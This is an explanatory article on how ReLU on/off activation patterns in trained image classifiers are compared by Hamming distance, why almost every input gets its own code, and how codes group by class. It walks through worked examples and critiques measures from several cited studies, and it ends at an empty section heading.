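# How ReLU activation patterns group by class and concept in trained classifiers

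## On/off codes and how they are compared

Each rectified linear unit (ReLU) in a neural network is either on or off for a given input. In a trained classifier, inputs of the same class have similar on/off patterns, but almost no two inputs have exactly the same pattern.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021) reported both halves of this finding together in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, using fully connected and convolutional classifiers trained on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They likened the patterns to hash codes, the strings that a search system attaches to its records, and specifically to hash codes that are similar for similar records. The two halves are compatible because two strings of several thousand bits can match at almost every position without being identical.

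### From a neuron to a code

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get a number z called the pre-activation. A ReLU neuron then outputs max(0, z), and is called on when z is positive and off otherwise. An input's *activation code* lists the states of all the hidden neurons in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The part from a single layer is the *layer code*. Papers call these strings activation patterns, neural codes, submasks, spline codes or bit vectors, among other names, and the strings do not always cover the same part of the network. He and colleagues mostly use the whole network's code, while *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) uses only the last layer's code.

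All inputs with the same whole-network code form a *linear region*. Sharing a layer code is a weaker condition, since two inputs can match on every neuron of the last layer but differ in earlier layers.

The *Hamming distance* between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ, and the normalised distance is that number divided by the code's length. For example, a network could take inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and have one hidden layer of three neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ − 1, z₂ = x₂ − 2 and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 5.

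| Point | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 3) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| Q = (0, 3) | −1 | 1 | −2 | 010 |
| R = (0, 0) | −1 | −2 | −5 | 000 |

The codes of P and Q differ in the first and third bits, so the distance between them is 2. The codes of Q and R differ only in the second bit, so their distance is 1, and those of P and R differ in all three bits, so their distance is 3. Q is three units from both P and R in the plane, but its code is closer to R's. The distant point (9, 7) has the same code as P, 111, so the distance between their codes is 0.

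Three bits allow eight strings, but this network can produce only seven. The code 001 is impossible because it would need x₁ to be at most 1 and x₂ to be at most 2 while their sum exceeds 5. Larger networks have many more such gaps. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) built a toy network with six hidden neurons in two layers and counted 22 regions, although six bits allow 64 strings.

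Each neuron in the example switches at a straight line, and the Hamming distance between two points' codes is the number of lines that separate them. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) interpret the distance this way for networks with one hidden layer of any width. With more layers, the distance can undercount the crossings on a straight path, because a deeper neuron's switching boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. The path can then cross the same boundary twice, leaving the neuron in the state in which it began. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares such straight paths with the shortest paths between codes, and *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates two regions whose codes are closer to each other than to the code of a region between them. The 2021 paper on activation coding describes the distance as the smallest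 number of linear regions on any path between two inputs, but for deep networks it is safer to treat it as a lower bound on the number of boundaries a path must cross.

### One code, one affine map

Fixing the code removes the only nonlinear step in a plain ReLU network. The ReLU passes z on unchanged if the neuron is on and replaces it with zero if the neuron is off, which is to say that it multiplies z by the neuron's bit. For a whole layer this is multiplication by a mask D, a diagonal matrix with the layer code on its diagonal. Sudjianto and colleagues substitute the masks into one layer after another until a single formula remains. In the notation of Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, a network with two hidden layers computes

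f(x) = Kx + c, where K = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ and c = b₂ + W₂D₂b₁ + W₂D₂W₁D₁b₀.

The W's are the weight matrices and the b's are the biases. Each additional hidden layer adds one more W and one more D at the left of the product. The weights are the same for every input, and the masks depend on x only through its code, so the network applies the same affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to every input in a linear region.

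Suppose the three-neuron network has a single output, equal to the first activation minus the second plus twice the third. The output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 9 wherever the code is 111, 2 − x₂ wherever it is 010, and 0 wherever it is 000. P and (9, 7) both have code 111, but their outputs are 3 and 25. A network processes two inputs with the same code identically in the sense that it applies the same formula to both, though the results can differ. The line between two predicted classes can even run through the middle of a region.

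*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) argues that codes that are close but not equal correspond to similar affine maps "in expectation", provided that no neuron's weights are unusually large. This condition matters because a single flipped bit can change the map substantially. In the example, switching off the third neuron changes the formula from 3x₁ + x₂ − 9 to x₁ − x₂ + 1, which reverses the sign on x₂. In a layer of thousands of neurons, a single bit will usually matter far less, but the Hamming distance counts every bit equally, whether or not anything later in the network depends on it.

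### Codes from convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position of the image, and the outputs of one filter make up a channel. The literal way to read a code from such a layer is to record one bit per channel and position. The affine formula still holds, as Pérez-Corral and colleagues note, because a convolution is multiplication by a large structured matrix. (Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, adds choices that the ReLU bits do not record.)

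These codes are very long. In *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023) took codes from 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs from a thousand classes. Each of the first four layers gave 802,816 bits per image (in the first layer, 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). Each of the last three gave 100,352, and the whole code has about 6.3 million bits.

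On/off codes also depend on position. If an object moves across the frame, a channel with four positions might be on at the first two for one image and at the last two for another. The codes would then be 1100 and 0011, which differ in every bit. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording only the fraction of positions at which each channel is on, which is one half for both images here. These fractions are no longer a code, and two images with equal fractions can lie in different linear regions. For fully connected networks, the paper keeps binary codes and Hamming distance.

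Other studies take one short code per position. Black and colleagues take a code for each token (a word or piece of a word) from one layer of the language model GPT-2 small, then cluster the tokens by Hamming distance. They also take one code per spatial position in the image classifier InceptionV1, though the image clusters they display come from real-valued activations. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so its bits record the sign of the pre-activation and no longer fix an exact affine map. To get true ReLU codes from Transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-2, Pérez-Corral and colleagues put ReLUs into the feed-forward blocks and read the codes there. Their analysis excludes the attention layers, which mix information between tokens.

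Per-image and per-position results are not interchangeable. Per-image codes can indicate whether the network responds similarly to two photographs of dogs, while per-position codes can indicate whether it responds similarly to two patches of fur. Short codes are also more likely to be identical than long ones, so a duplicate count for one kind of code does not apply to the other.

### Measures, and what each can show

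The usual measure of uniqueness is the *redundancy ratio* of He and colleagues, (n − m)/n, where n inputs produce m distinct codes. It is zero when every input has its own code. P, Q, R and (9, 7) produce three codes, which gives 1/4. In their conclusion, He and colleagues instead describe the ratio as the share of examples that have a code in common with another example, which would give 2/4. The formula is the definition to use. The ratio depends on the sample, since shared codes become more likely with more inputs, and it carries no information about class, since an untrained network can also score zero.

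The *within-class distance* is the average Hamming distance between the codes of two inputs from the same class, and the *between-class distance* is the average for two inputs from different classes. Both can be computed from the neurons' *firing rates*. A neuron's firing rate is the share of inputs, overall or within one class, for which it is on. If a neuron has firing rate p in one class and q in another, two random inputs disagree on that neuron with probability 2p(1 − p) if both come from the first class, 2q(1 − q) if both come from the second, and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if one comes from each. The third probability exceeds the average of the first two by (p − q)². Summing over all neurons shows that the between-class distance exceeds the average of the two within-class distances by exactly the sum of the squared differences in firing rate.

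Apart from sampling noise, the gap can never be negative, so a positive gap alone is weak evidence. Any difference in firing rates will produce one, including a difference that the images had before training. The size of the gap matters relative to the within-class distance and to the same gap in an untrained network. Even with a positive gap, a scattered class can have a larger distance within itself than to another class. For example, a neuron that is on for 40 per cent of one class and never for the other contributes 0.48 to the first class's own distance but only 0.40 to the between-class distance. Comparisons across layers can also mislead, because the normalised distance between random inputs is about 0.18 in a layer whose neurons are each on for a tenth of inputs, against 0.5 in a layer whose neurons are on half the time.

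The count of differing bits can also measure how an input's code changes during training. The *flip rate* is the average share of code bits that change between two points in training, for the same inputs. Pérez-Corral and colleagues compute it for each layer after every training batch, using a fixed set of validation inputs, and then average over the layers so that narrow and wide layers count equally. A low flip rate means that the codes have settled, but not necessarily into class groups.

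Averages can hide the fact that a class forms several separate clumps, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. *k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classification* gives an input the most common label among the k stored examples with the closest codes, so its accuracy is high whenever neighbours share a class, however many clumps there are. But kNN on raw MNIST pixels already labels well over 90 per cent of test digits correctly, so its accuracy on codes must be compared with its accuracy on pixels to judge what the network contributes. Logistic regression, which He and colleagues also ran on codes, can succeed even where plain distances show no grouping, because it learns a weight for each bit from labelled examples.

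K-Means works without labels. It divides the codes into K clusters so that each code lies near its cluster's average, which for binary codes is a list of firing rates. If the clusters match the classes, the classes are the dominant structure in the codes, which is a stronger finding than good kNN accuracy. The result depends on how the clusters are given labels. He and colleagues describe in their appendix trying each pairing of a cluster with a label, calculating the accuracy within that cluster, and reporting the highest figure. Read literally, that is the purity of the best single cluster, which could be near 100 per cent even if the other clusters mix many classes, so their K-Means numbers deserve caution.

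Jamil and colleagues use a spectral partition instead. They treat each image as a node in a graph and join every pair with a link whose strength is one minus the normalised Hamming distance. They then form the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has each node's total link strength on the diagonal and the negated link strengths elsewhere. The eigenvector for its second-smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler vector, assigns each image a number, and the sign of that number puts the image in one of two groups, with strong links mostly inside the groups and weak ones between them. The split uses no labels, but the choice of bits does, because Jamil and colleagues first picked the 1,000 bits per layer that best predicted the class on training images before computing distances. Their results therefore show that some bits separate two classes, but not that the full layer code does.

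They also compare codes with real-valued activations from the *penultimate layer*, the hidden layer just before the one that computes the class scores. In ResNet-50 it holds 2,048 numbers, computed by averaging the last ReLU layer's 100,352 outputs over positions.

Codes can also be compared visually with t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. He and colleagues used it to map the codes of MNIST digits from a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the digits formed ten patches with clear borders. Like kNN, the map reflects local neighbourhoods. It does not preserve the distances between clusters, so the white space between the patches does not measure how far apart the classes' codes are.

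## Why almost every input has its own code

Even before training, a single layer of random weights gives different inputs different codes if it is wide enough. For most data, the necessary width is modest.

### The angle rule for a random layer

This example uses one layer of ReLU neurons with no biases and with weights drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero. A neuron with weight vector w is on for an input x when w·x is positive, meaning the angle between w and x is less than 90°. The neuron therefore switches between on and off at the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w.

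Two inputs x and y with an angle θ between them span a plane, and only the part of w in that plane affects the signs of w·x and w·y. Because the normal distribution is the same in every direction, this part of w is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle. The neuron is on for x when this part points into the half of the circle centred on x, and on for y when it points into the half centred on y. The two halves are rotated by θ from each other, so each contains a wedge of angle θ that lies outside the other. The neuron separates the inputs when this part of w points into either wedge, which happens with probability 2θ/2π = θ/π, or θ/180 with θ in degrees.

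Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, state that the expected share of a set of random hyperplanes that separates two points equals the angle between the points divided by 180°. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses this fraction, called the angular distance, to analyse random networks with many layers.

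For inputs 10° apart, the probability that a neuron separates them is 10/180, or 1/18. The inputs have identical codes only if no neuron separates them, which has probability (17/18)ⁿ for n independent neurons.

| Neurons | Expected number of differing bits | Chance of identical codes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 100 | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 56 | about 10⁻²⁵ |

With 1,000 neurons the two codes agree on about 94 per cent of their bits and are still practically certain to differ somewhere.

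The last two columns both assume that each neuron's weights point in a random direction unrelated to the inputs. The chance of identical codes also requires the neurons to be independent of one another, but the expected number of differing bits does not, because expectations add up even when neurons are related. If a layer of 1,000 neurons consisted of 100 different neurons in ten copies each, the expected difference would still be 56 bits, but the chance of identical codes would rise to 0.3 per cent. Training breaks these assumptions because it adjusts all the neurons to the same images. A convolutional layer breaks independence even before training, because it applies the same filter at every position.

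The 60,000 training images of MNIST form 1.8 billion pairs, and any pair could share a code. Even if the images in every pair were only 10° apart, about 370 random neurons would reduce the expected number of pairs that share a code to one. Ten times as many images would require only about 80 more neurons. Similarly, Plan and Vershynin prove that, for any finite set of points, the number of random hyperplanes needed to reproduce all the angles between them to a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of points. With that many hyperplanes, any two points that share a code must be within that accuracy of each other.

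The exceptions are inputs separated by very small angles. Two inputs 1° apart have about a 0.4 per cent chance of sharing a code in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a network without biases gives x and any positive multiple of x the same code. These inputs are 0° apart, so a digit and a dimmed copy of it would always match in such a network, however wide the layer.

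### Redundancy in trained and untrained classifiers

He and colleagues measured the redundancy ratio on nine trained convolutional networks. Five classified MNIST digits (VGG-18, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNeXt-26 and DenseNet-28) and four classified CIFAR-10 photographs (VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32). The ratio was almost zero in every case, which is unsurprising for codes this long. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 alone has 65,536 bits, one for each of 64 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions. An input's whole-network code is unique if its code in any one layer is unique, even if the later layers' codes repeat more often.

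The experiments on layer width by He and colleagues are more informative, because they include networks too small to give most inputs their own code. They trained 115 fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, at 23 widths from 3 to 100 neurons, and 200 networks with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10, at 20 widths from 10 to 200 neurons per layer. On MNIST, the ratio is nearly 1 for the narrowest networks, on both training and test images, and falls to almost 0 as width increases. On CIFAR-10, it falls from about 0.1 on training images and 0.04 on test images to almost 0. No one seems to have repeated these measurements in 2025 or 2026.

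The MNIST curve is highest for the smallest networks because they have fewer possible codes than there are training images. Three neurons allow at most eight codes, so the ratio for 60,000 images must be at least 0.9998. Ten neurons allow 1,024 codes, so the ratio must still be at least 0.98. Only with 16 or more neurons do the possible codes outnumber the images. The narrowest CIFAR-10 networks have 50 hidden neurons in total, which allow about 10¹⁵ codes. Because the two curves start at such different network sizes, their starting heights do not show that photographs are easier to tell apart than digits.

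The ratio of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 means that there were about 5,000 fewer codes than images among the 50,000 images. If the 50 bits were independent and each equally likely to be on or off, almost certainly no two images would share a code. The bits of these small trained networks must therefore be strongly related, heavily skewed towards on or off, or both. The ratio is lower on the test images at least partly because there are only 10,000 of them.

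Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues had already found nearly unique codes in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on MNIST, reaching 96.03 per cent test accuracy, and nearly every image had its own linear region. They reported that less than 1 per cent of inputs share a region in simple MNIST networks.

They also tested how much these separate regions affect the result. For Inception-v3, a much larger image classifier, they computed the affine map that the network applied to each MNIST training image. They then used K-Means to sort the maps into ten clusters for each of the ten outputs, and replaced each test image's own map with the nearest cluster average. Accuracy fell only from 99.08 to 96.60 per cent, so the differences between maps within a cluster evidently had little effect on the predicted class,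 although picking the nearest average still required the image's own map. In a ResNet-152, the same substitution reduced accuracy more, from 98.92 to 81.66 per cent.

Unique codes do not depend on training. He and colleagues also found a ratio of almost zero for untrained fully connected networks on MNIST, in an experiment with hidden layers of 40, 50 and 60 neurons. The angle rule makes this plausible. If every pair of training images were 60° apart, each neuron would separate a pair with probability 1/3. With 50 neurons, a pair would then have identical codes with probability (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.6 in a billion, so the 1.8 billion pairs would produce about three matches. Real pairs differ in angle, and the closest ones will match more often, but a few dozen random neurons are clearly about enough to give almost every image its own code. The untrained networks' codes were still poor at identifying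 the digit.

Uniqueness is also weak evidence of overfitting. Sudjianto and colleagues found that, in a network trained on credit data, 98.2 per cent of the regions containing training data had only one input or only one class. They describe such regions as a sign of overfitting and attribute them to networks having too many parameters. But untrained networks also isolate inputs, even though they haven't been fitted to any data. Their practical concern is still reasonable, because when a region contains a single training input, there is no other data to check the formula that applies there.

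### Do random inputs share codes?

He and colleagues argue that this uniqueness holds only for the kind of data the network trained on. In their MNIST networks, they computed codes for random points drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 1 around the origin, and found a redundancy ratio above 0.8. They hypothesize that training shrinks the linear regions around the data but does little to regions far away. To support this, they measured how far a line in a random direction stays inside a single region, and found shorter lengths around real digits than around random points.

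The random points lie much closer to the origin than the digits do, which allows a simpler explanation. He and colleagues scaled every pixel to between 0 and 1 and considered the digits and the random points comparable in scale, but their norms (distances from the origin) differ by a factor of about 9. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and more than half the volume of a 784-dimensional unit ball lies beyond radius 0.999. Nearly every random point therefore has a norm very close to 1, with coordinates of about 1/28 in typical size, and resembles very faint noise. A typical MNIST image has a norm of about 9, and a digit made of 100 fully white pixels on black has a norm of 10.

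Without biases, this would make no difference, because an input's length would not affect its code. Random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron would separate two random points with probability close to 1/2, and 50 random neurons would give almost every point its own code. The angle rule therefore predicts a ratio near 0, but He and colleagues found one above 0.8.

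Biases could account for the discrepancy. For a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a bias of 0.1, w·x has a standard deviation of 1/28, or 0.036, over the random points, so it outweighs the bias and turns the neuron off for only about 0.3 per cent of them. If a layer had 50 such neurons, responding independently and with biases of 0.1 or −0.1, about 88 per cent of the random points would have the same code. That alone would put the ratio above 0.8. For inputs of norm 9 in random directions, the standard deviation of w·x is 0.32, and the same neuron would be on for about 62 per cent of inputs.

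This explanation is an inference. He and colleagues do not report the sizes of the biases in their networks, and the figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. Hanin and Rolnick provide some support for it. They show that input scale matters little in a network with very small biases, except close to the origin, and they observe that biases grow during training, which widens the region where scale matters. The longer lines around random points are also consistent with this explanation. A first-layer neuron's switching boundary lies at a distance from the origin equal to its bias divided by the length of its weight vector, so larger biases leave more open space around the origin.

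Some evidence suggests that distant regions change noticeably during training. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) follows a network as it learns to distinguish zeros from fours, and computes an upper limit on the number of regions in a small sphere around each of many points. The limit tended to fall over the first several epochs (passes through the training data) and then rise, around training images, test images and two kinds of random data. This evidence is inconclusive because an upper limit can move differently from the true count, and a two-digit task is small. A direct test would be to scale the random points to norm 9 and count the codes again. A ratio near zero would mean that the points had shared codes mainly because their norms were small, rather than because they were unlike digits.

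### Few patterns, but far more than there are images

Hanin and Rolnick call the number of activation patterns in deep networks surprisingly small compared with the theoretical maximum. This doesn't conflict with almost every image having its own code. N neurons allow 2ᴺ possible patterns, and with carefully chosen weights, the number a network produces can grow exponentially with its depth. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) constructs a network with four neurons per layer and d layers that has 2ᵈ linear regions at initialization.

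Ordinary random weights give far fewer. For a network with N neurons and d input dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected number of regions in a large enough cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d! if N ≥ d, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ d.

The constant T depends on how steeply the pre-activations change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster around particular values. Depth does not appear in the formula, although it can affect T. A less formal argument gives an average total over the whole input space of at most about Nᵈ/d!, the same as for a single layer of N neurons when N is much larger than d.

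With one input dimension, a region ends wherever a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. A neuron creates many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times, which rarely happens with random weights. Each neuron therefore adds only a few boundaries per unit of length, and the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. With d input dimensions, it grows in proportion to Nᵈ.

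The theorem requires randomly distributed biases and a limit on how steep the pre-activations become. It also excludes shared weights, and therefore convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for those. The proof does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so they counted regions in fully connected networks training on MNIST. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count began near N²/2, dipped slightly and then recovered over 20 epochs. When they randomised some labels, which forced the network to memorise, the count along lines through the origin and a digit rose only slightly from its initial value of about N.

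Region counts from different papers are not always comparable. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies six common definitions of a linear region. Hanin and Rolnick call a set of inputs with the same code an activation region, and use "linear region" for a connected area where the network's slope is constant. There can be fewer linear regions than activation regions, for instance when a whole layer is off and many codes give the same constant output. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats the two as equal, assuming that regions whose codes differ in one neuron never have the same slope.

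In the estimate Nᵈ/d!, the exponent d is the input dimension, which is large for images. With 10,000 neurons and the 784 pixels of MNIST, the estimate is about 10¹²⁰⁵ strings. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible strings, but far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The one-layer networks of He and colleagues had at most 100 neurons, fewer than the number of pixels, so the bound for them is 2ᴺ, which allows every possible string.

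Two images get different codes only if a boundary passes between them, so a large number of regions does not guarantee unique codes. Most of the regions could lie where there are no images. Hanin and Rolnick prove that every activation region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Therefore, if even one neuron switches anywhere on the line between two images, they have different codes. A network with thousands of neurons has thousands of boundaries that this line could cross.

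When inputs have few dimensions, the estimate is much smaller, and inputs do share codes. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the distinct codes of the training inputs in four fully connected networks, two trained for regression (predicting a number) and two for classification.

| Task | Input dimensions | Hidden neurons | Training inputs | Distinct codes | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
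| Noisy wave (regression) | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 0.96 |
| Concentric circles (classification) | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 0.67 |
| Boston house prices (regression) | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 0.62 |
| Credit risk (classification) | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 0.06 |

For the wave, the estimate is about 160 regions for 1,600 inputs, so most inputs have to share a code. For the circles it is about 12,800 regions, but these are spread over the whole plane, and the inputs occupied only 530 of them. For the credit data it is about 10³⁷, and most applicants had their own code even though the network was no larger than the one for the wave. The house-price network had only 40 neurons, so its ratio reflects its small size as well as its 13 input dimensions.

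## How codes group by class in late layers

Codes that are all different can still group by class, as long as the codes of two inputs from the same class match on more bits, on average, than those of two inputs from different classes. In a thousand-bit code, a few dozen extra matching bits can be enough to tell the classes apart.

### How firing rates separate the classes

A neuron with firing rate p in class A and q in class B makes the between-class distance exceed the average of the two within-class distances by

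p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

The result also has a geometric form. As Chaudhari and Moura note, the Hamming distance between two codes equals their squared Euclidean distance, because each differing bit adds 1 to both. For any two clouds of points, the average squared distance between points in different clouds equals the mean of the average squared distances within each cloud, plus the squared distance between the clouds' centres. The centre of a class's codes is its list of firing rates, so the squared distance between two classes' centres is the sum of (p − q)² over all neurons. Because the differences are squared, one neuron with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 separates two classes as much as 64 neurons whose rates differ by 0.1 each.

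For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might have 900 with a firing rate of 0.3 in both classes, which carry no information about class. The other 100 have a firing rate of 0.9 in class A and 0.1 in class B. The codes of two random inputs differ at each of the 900 neurons with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. They differ at each of the 100 with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the inputs share a class and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if they do not.

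| Pair of inputs | Differing bits among the 900 | Differing bits among the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 900 × 0.42 = 378 | 100 × 0.18 = 18 | 396 |
| Different classes | 900 × 0.42 = 378 | 100 × 0.82 = 82 | 460 |

Two inputs of the same class differ in almost 40 per cent of their bits. If the neurons fire independently within each class, the chance that two such inputs have identical codes is below 10⁻²²⁰. The classes still separate well, because the average distance between inputs of different classes is 64 bits larger than the average within a class, and both distances have a standard deviation of only about 15 bits. A random same-class pair is farther apart than a random different-class pair only about one time in 650. kNN separates the classes even better because it uses only the closest codes. With 5,000 stored examples per class, a typical input's nearest neighbour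 would be roughly 345 bits away in its own class and roughly 410 bits away in the other.

Real neurons are correlated, which widens the spread of the distances without changing their averages. If the 900 uninformative neurons were 90 different neurons in ten copies each, the standard deviation would rise from 15 bits to 47, and a same-class pair would be farther apart than a pair from different classes about one time in six. Correlation among the 100 informative neurons is worse. If all 100 were copies of one neuron, they would all be off for a tenth of class A, and those inputs would look like class B. The averages would still be 396 and 460, so average distances cannot show whether individual inputs group with their own class.

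*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) converted the activations of WideResNet, a convolutional classifier, to bits and calculated each neuron's firing rate on CIFAR-10 photographs of deer. In a network trained to produce binary codes, most rates were close to 0 or 1. In the ordinary WideResNet they were not, so the codes of two deer images could differ at many neurons. The ordinary network's codes were not quite ReLU codes, because each neuron's threshold was set to match the proportion of ones in the other network instead of being zero.

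### The first demonstration on MNIST

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) gave an early demonstration of grouping in a trained classifier in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*. They viewed a ReLU network as a collection of linear subnetworks, one for each set of neurons that can be on together, and hypothesised that similar subnetworks respond to similar inputs. To test this, they trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST until its error on held-out images stopped improving. They recorded the 1,000-bit codes of its penultimate layer for all 10,000 test images.

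A t-SNE map of these codes had ten distinct clusters, one for each digit. Codes from the same layer of an untrained network formed no visible clusters. The first hidden layer of an untrained network did show some structure, as the angle rule would predict if images of the same digit tend to be separated by smaller angles. Training therefore produced the clear clusters in the late layer, although the images already had some grouping.

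They also classified the test images by kNN on the codes, choosing k on held-out images. For the ReLU network, kNN made 158 errors and the network itself made 161. The difference is too small to matter, especially as the results varied slightly between runs. kNN on raw MNIST pixels typically makes about 300 errors on this test set, so using the trained layer's codes roughly halves the number of errors.

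The same experiment covered two other kinds of network, local winner-take-all and maxout, in which neurons compete within small groups. Their codes mark the winner of each group with a 1.

| Network | Errors by the network | Errors by kNN on codes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 161 | 158 |
| Local winner-take-all, with dropout | 142 | 154 |
| Maxout, with dropout | 116 | 131 |
| Convolutional maxout | 52 | 65 |

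For each of the three competitive networks, kNN made 12 to 15 more errors than the network itself. kNN nearly matched the ReLU network, its closest result in the table, but that network was the least accurate of the four. Still, the more accurate a network was, the fewer errors kNN made on its codes.

In a more controlled comparison, Srivastava and colleagues trained networks with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The networks had three hidden layers of 800 ReLU neurons, and both methods used the same five random starting points. They paused dropout training once the validation error matched the best error reached without dropout. At that stage, kNN did about equally well on both sets of codes. With further dropout training, the validation error fell and the codes improved too. This suggests that dropout improves the codes mainly by making the network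 more accurate.

### A thousand classes

MNIST is an easy test because even its raw pixels group well by digit. Srivastava and colleagues also tested ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in a thousand classes. They used 4,096-bit codes from the penultimate layer. For each validation image, they found the 100 training images with the closest codes, weighted each by the inverse of its distance, and predicted the five classes with the largest total weight. The top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among those five, and random guessing would give an error of 99.5 per cent.

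| Network | Top-5 error of the network | Top-5 error of kNN on codes |
|---|---|---|
| DeCAF | 19.2% | 29.2% |
| Convnet | 13.5% | 20.38% |

The codes still clearly group by class with a thousand classes, but kNN on the codes no longer matches the network's accuracy. Some of the gap could come from kNN itself and some from discarding the sizes of the activations. The same paper examines the effect of discarding the sizes separately, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

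Srivastava and colleagues noted that the gap shrinks as networks improve, and they expected codes eventually to perform as well as activation values for retrieval and for transfer to new tasks. The gap shrank from 10 percentage points to about 7 between these two networks, but it hardly changed in relative terms, because kNN on codes made about one and a half times as many errors as the network in both cases. Two networks are also too few to establish a trend.

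They also used the Convnet-era codes for image search, retrieving the images whose codes were closest to that of a query photograph. They compared this with DiffHash, which learns binary codes from pairs of images labelled as same-class or different-class. They scored both by mean average precision, which is higher when images of the query's class come earlier in the results.

| Results considered | Network codes | DiffHash |
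|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| First 10 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| First 100 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

The network's codes were not trained for search, but they came within three points of DiffHash, a method designed for it. They fell further behind only when the search had to recover most of the images in a class, which suggests that the more distant members of a class are harder to separate from other classes. DiffHash learns only a linear projection of the network's features, and Srivastava and colleagues chose it partly to limit the effect of the extra supervision. A stronger hashing method might have widened the gap.

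### K-Means and kNN on convolutional networks

He and colleagues tested grouping on the same five MNIST networks in which they had found almost no repeated codes.

| Network | kNN accuracy | K-Means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

The kNN column is strong evidence that unique codes can group by class, because nearly every digit's closest codes belonged to the same digit even though almost no codes matched exactly. The K-Means column is harder to interpret.

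K-Means formed the clusters without the true labels, but He and colleagues used the labels to choose the figure in the table, which is the highest accuracy for any pairing of a cluster with a digit. If that figure is the accuracy within one cluster, it doesn't measure accuracy in the other nine. Two of the paper's results favour this reading. VGG-18's K-Means accuracy is higher than its kNN accuracy, even though kNN has a label for every stored example. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues describe K-Means accuracy of around 70 per cent for their widest fully connected networks, against around 50 per cent for kNN and logistic regression on the same codes. Clusters formed without labels would be unlikely to beat two methods trained on labels by 20 points across all images, but one unusually pure cluster could easily reach 70 per cent.

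On either reading, the DenseNet result shows that good kNN accuracy does not require one compact cluster per class. If 69.87 per cent is the accuracy over all ten clusters, K-Means could have scored about 70 per cent by putting two whole digits in each of two clusters, splitting two other digits evenly between two clusters each, and giving each of the remaining four digits its own cluster. kNN could still be almost perfect, because splitting or merging clusters does not change which codes are closest to each other. If 69.87 per cent is instead the accuracy within the best cluster, at least 30 per cent of every cluster was digits other than its main one, and K-Means must have divided the codes mainly by something other than digit, such as slant or stroke thickness.

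DenseNet-28 may differ from the other four networks because it is narrower. Its convolutions had 3 to 12 output channels, while theirs had 32 to 256. He et al. found that grouping improves with width in fully connected networks. On MNIST, all three methods had about 25 per cent accuracy in the narrowest networks. In the widest, kNN and logistic regression exceeded 90 per cent, but K-Means reached only about 70 per cent, close to the DenseNet figure. This explanation is still a guess, because they did not vary the DenseNet's width.

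### Can a class have its own set of codes?

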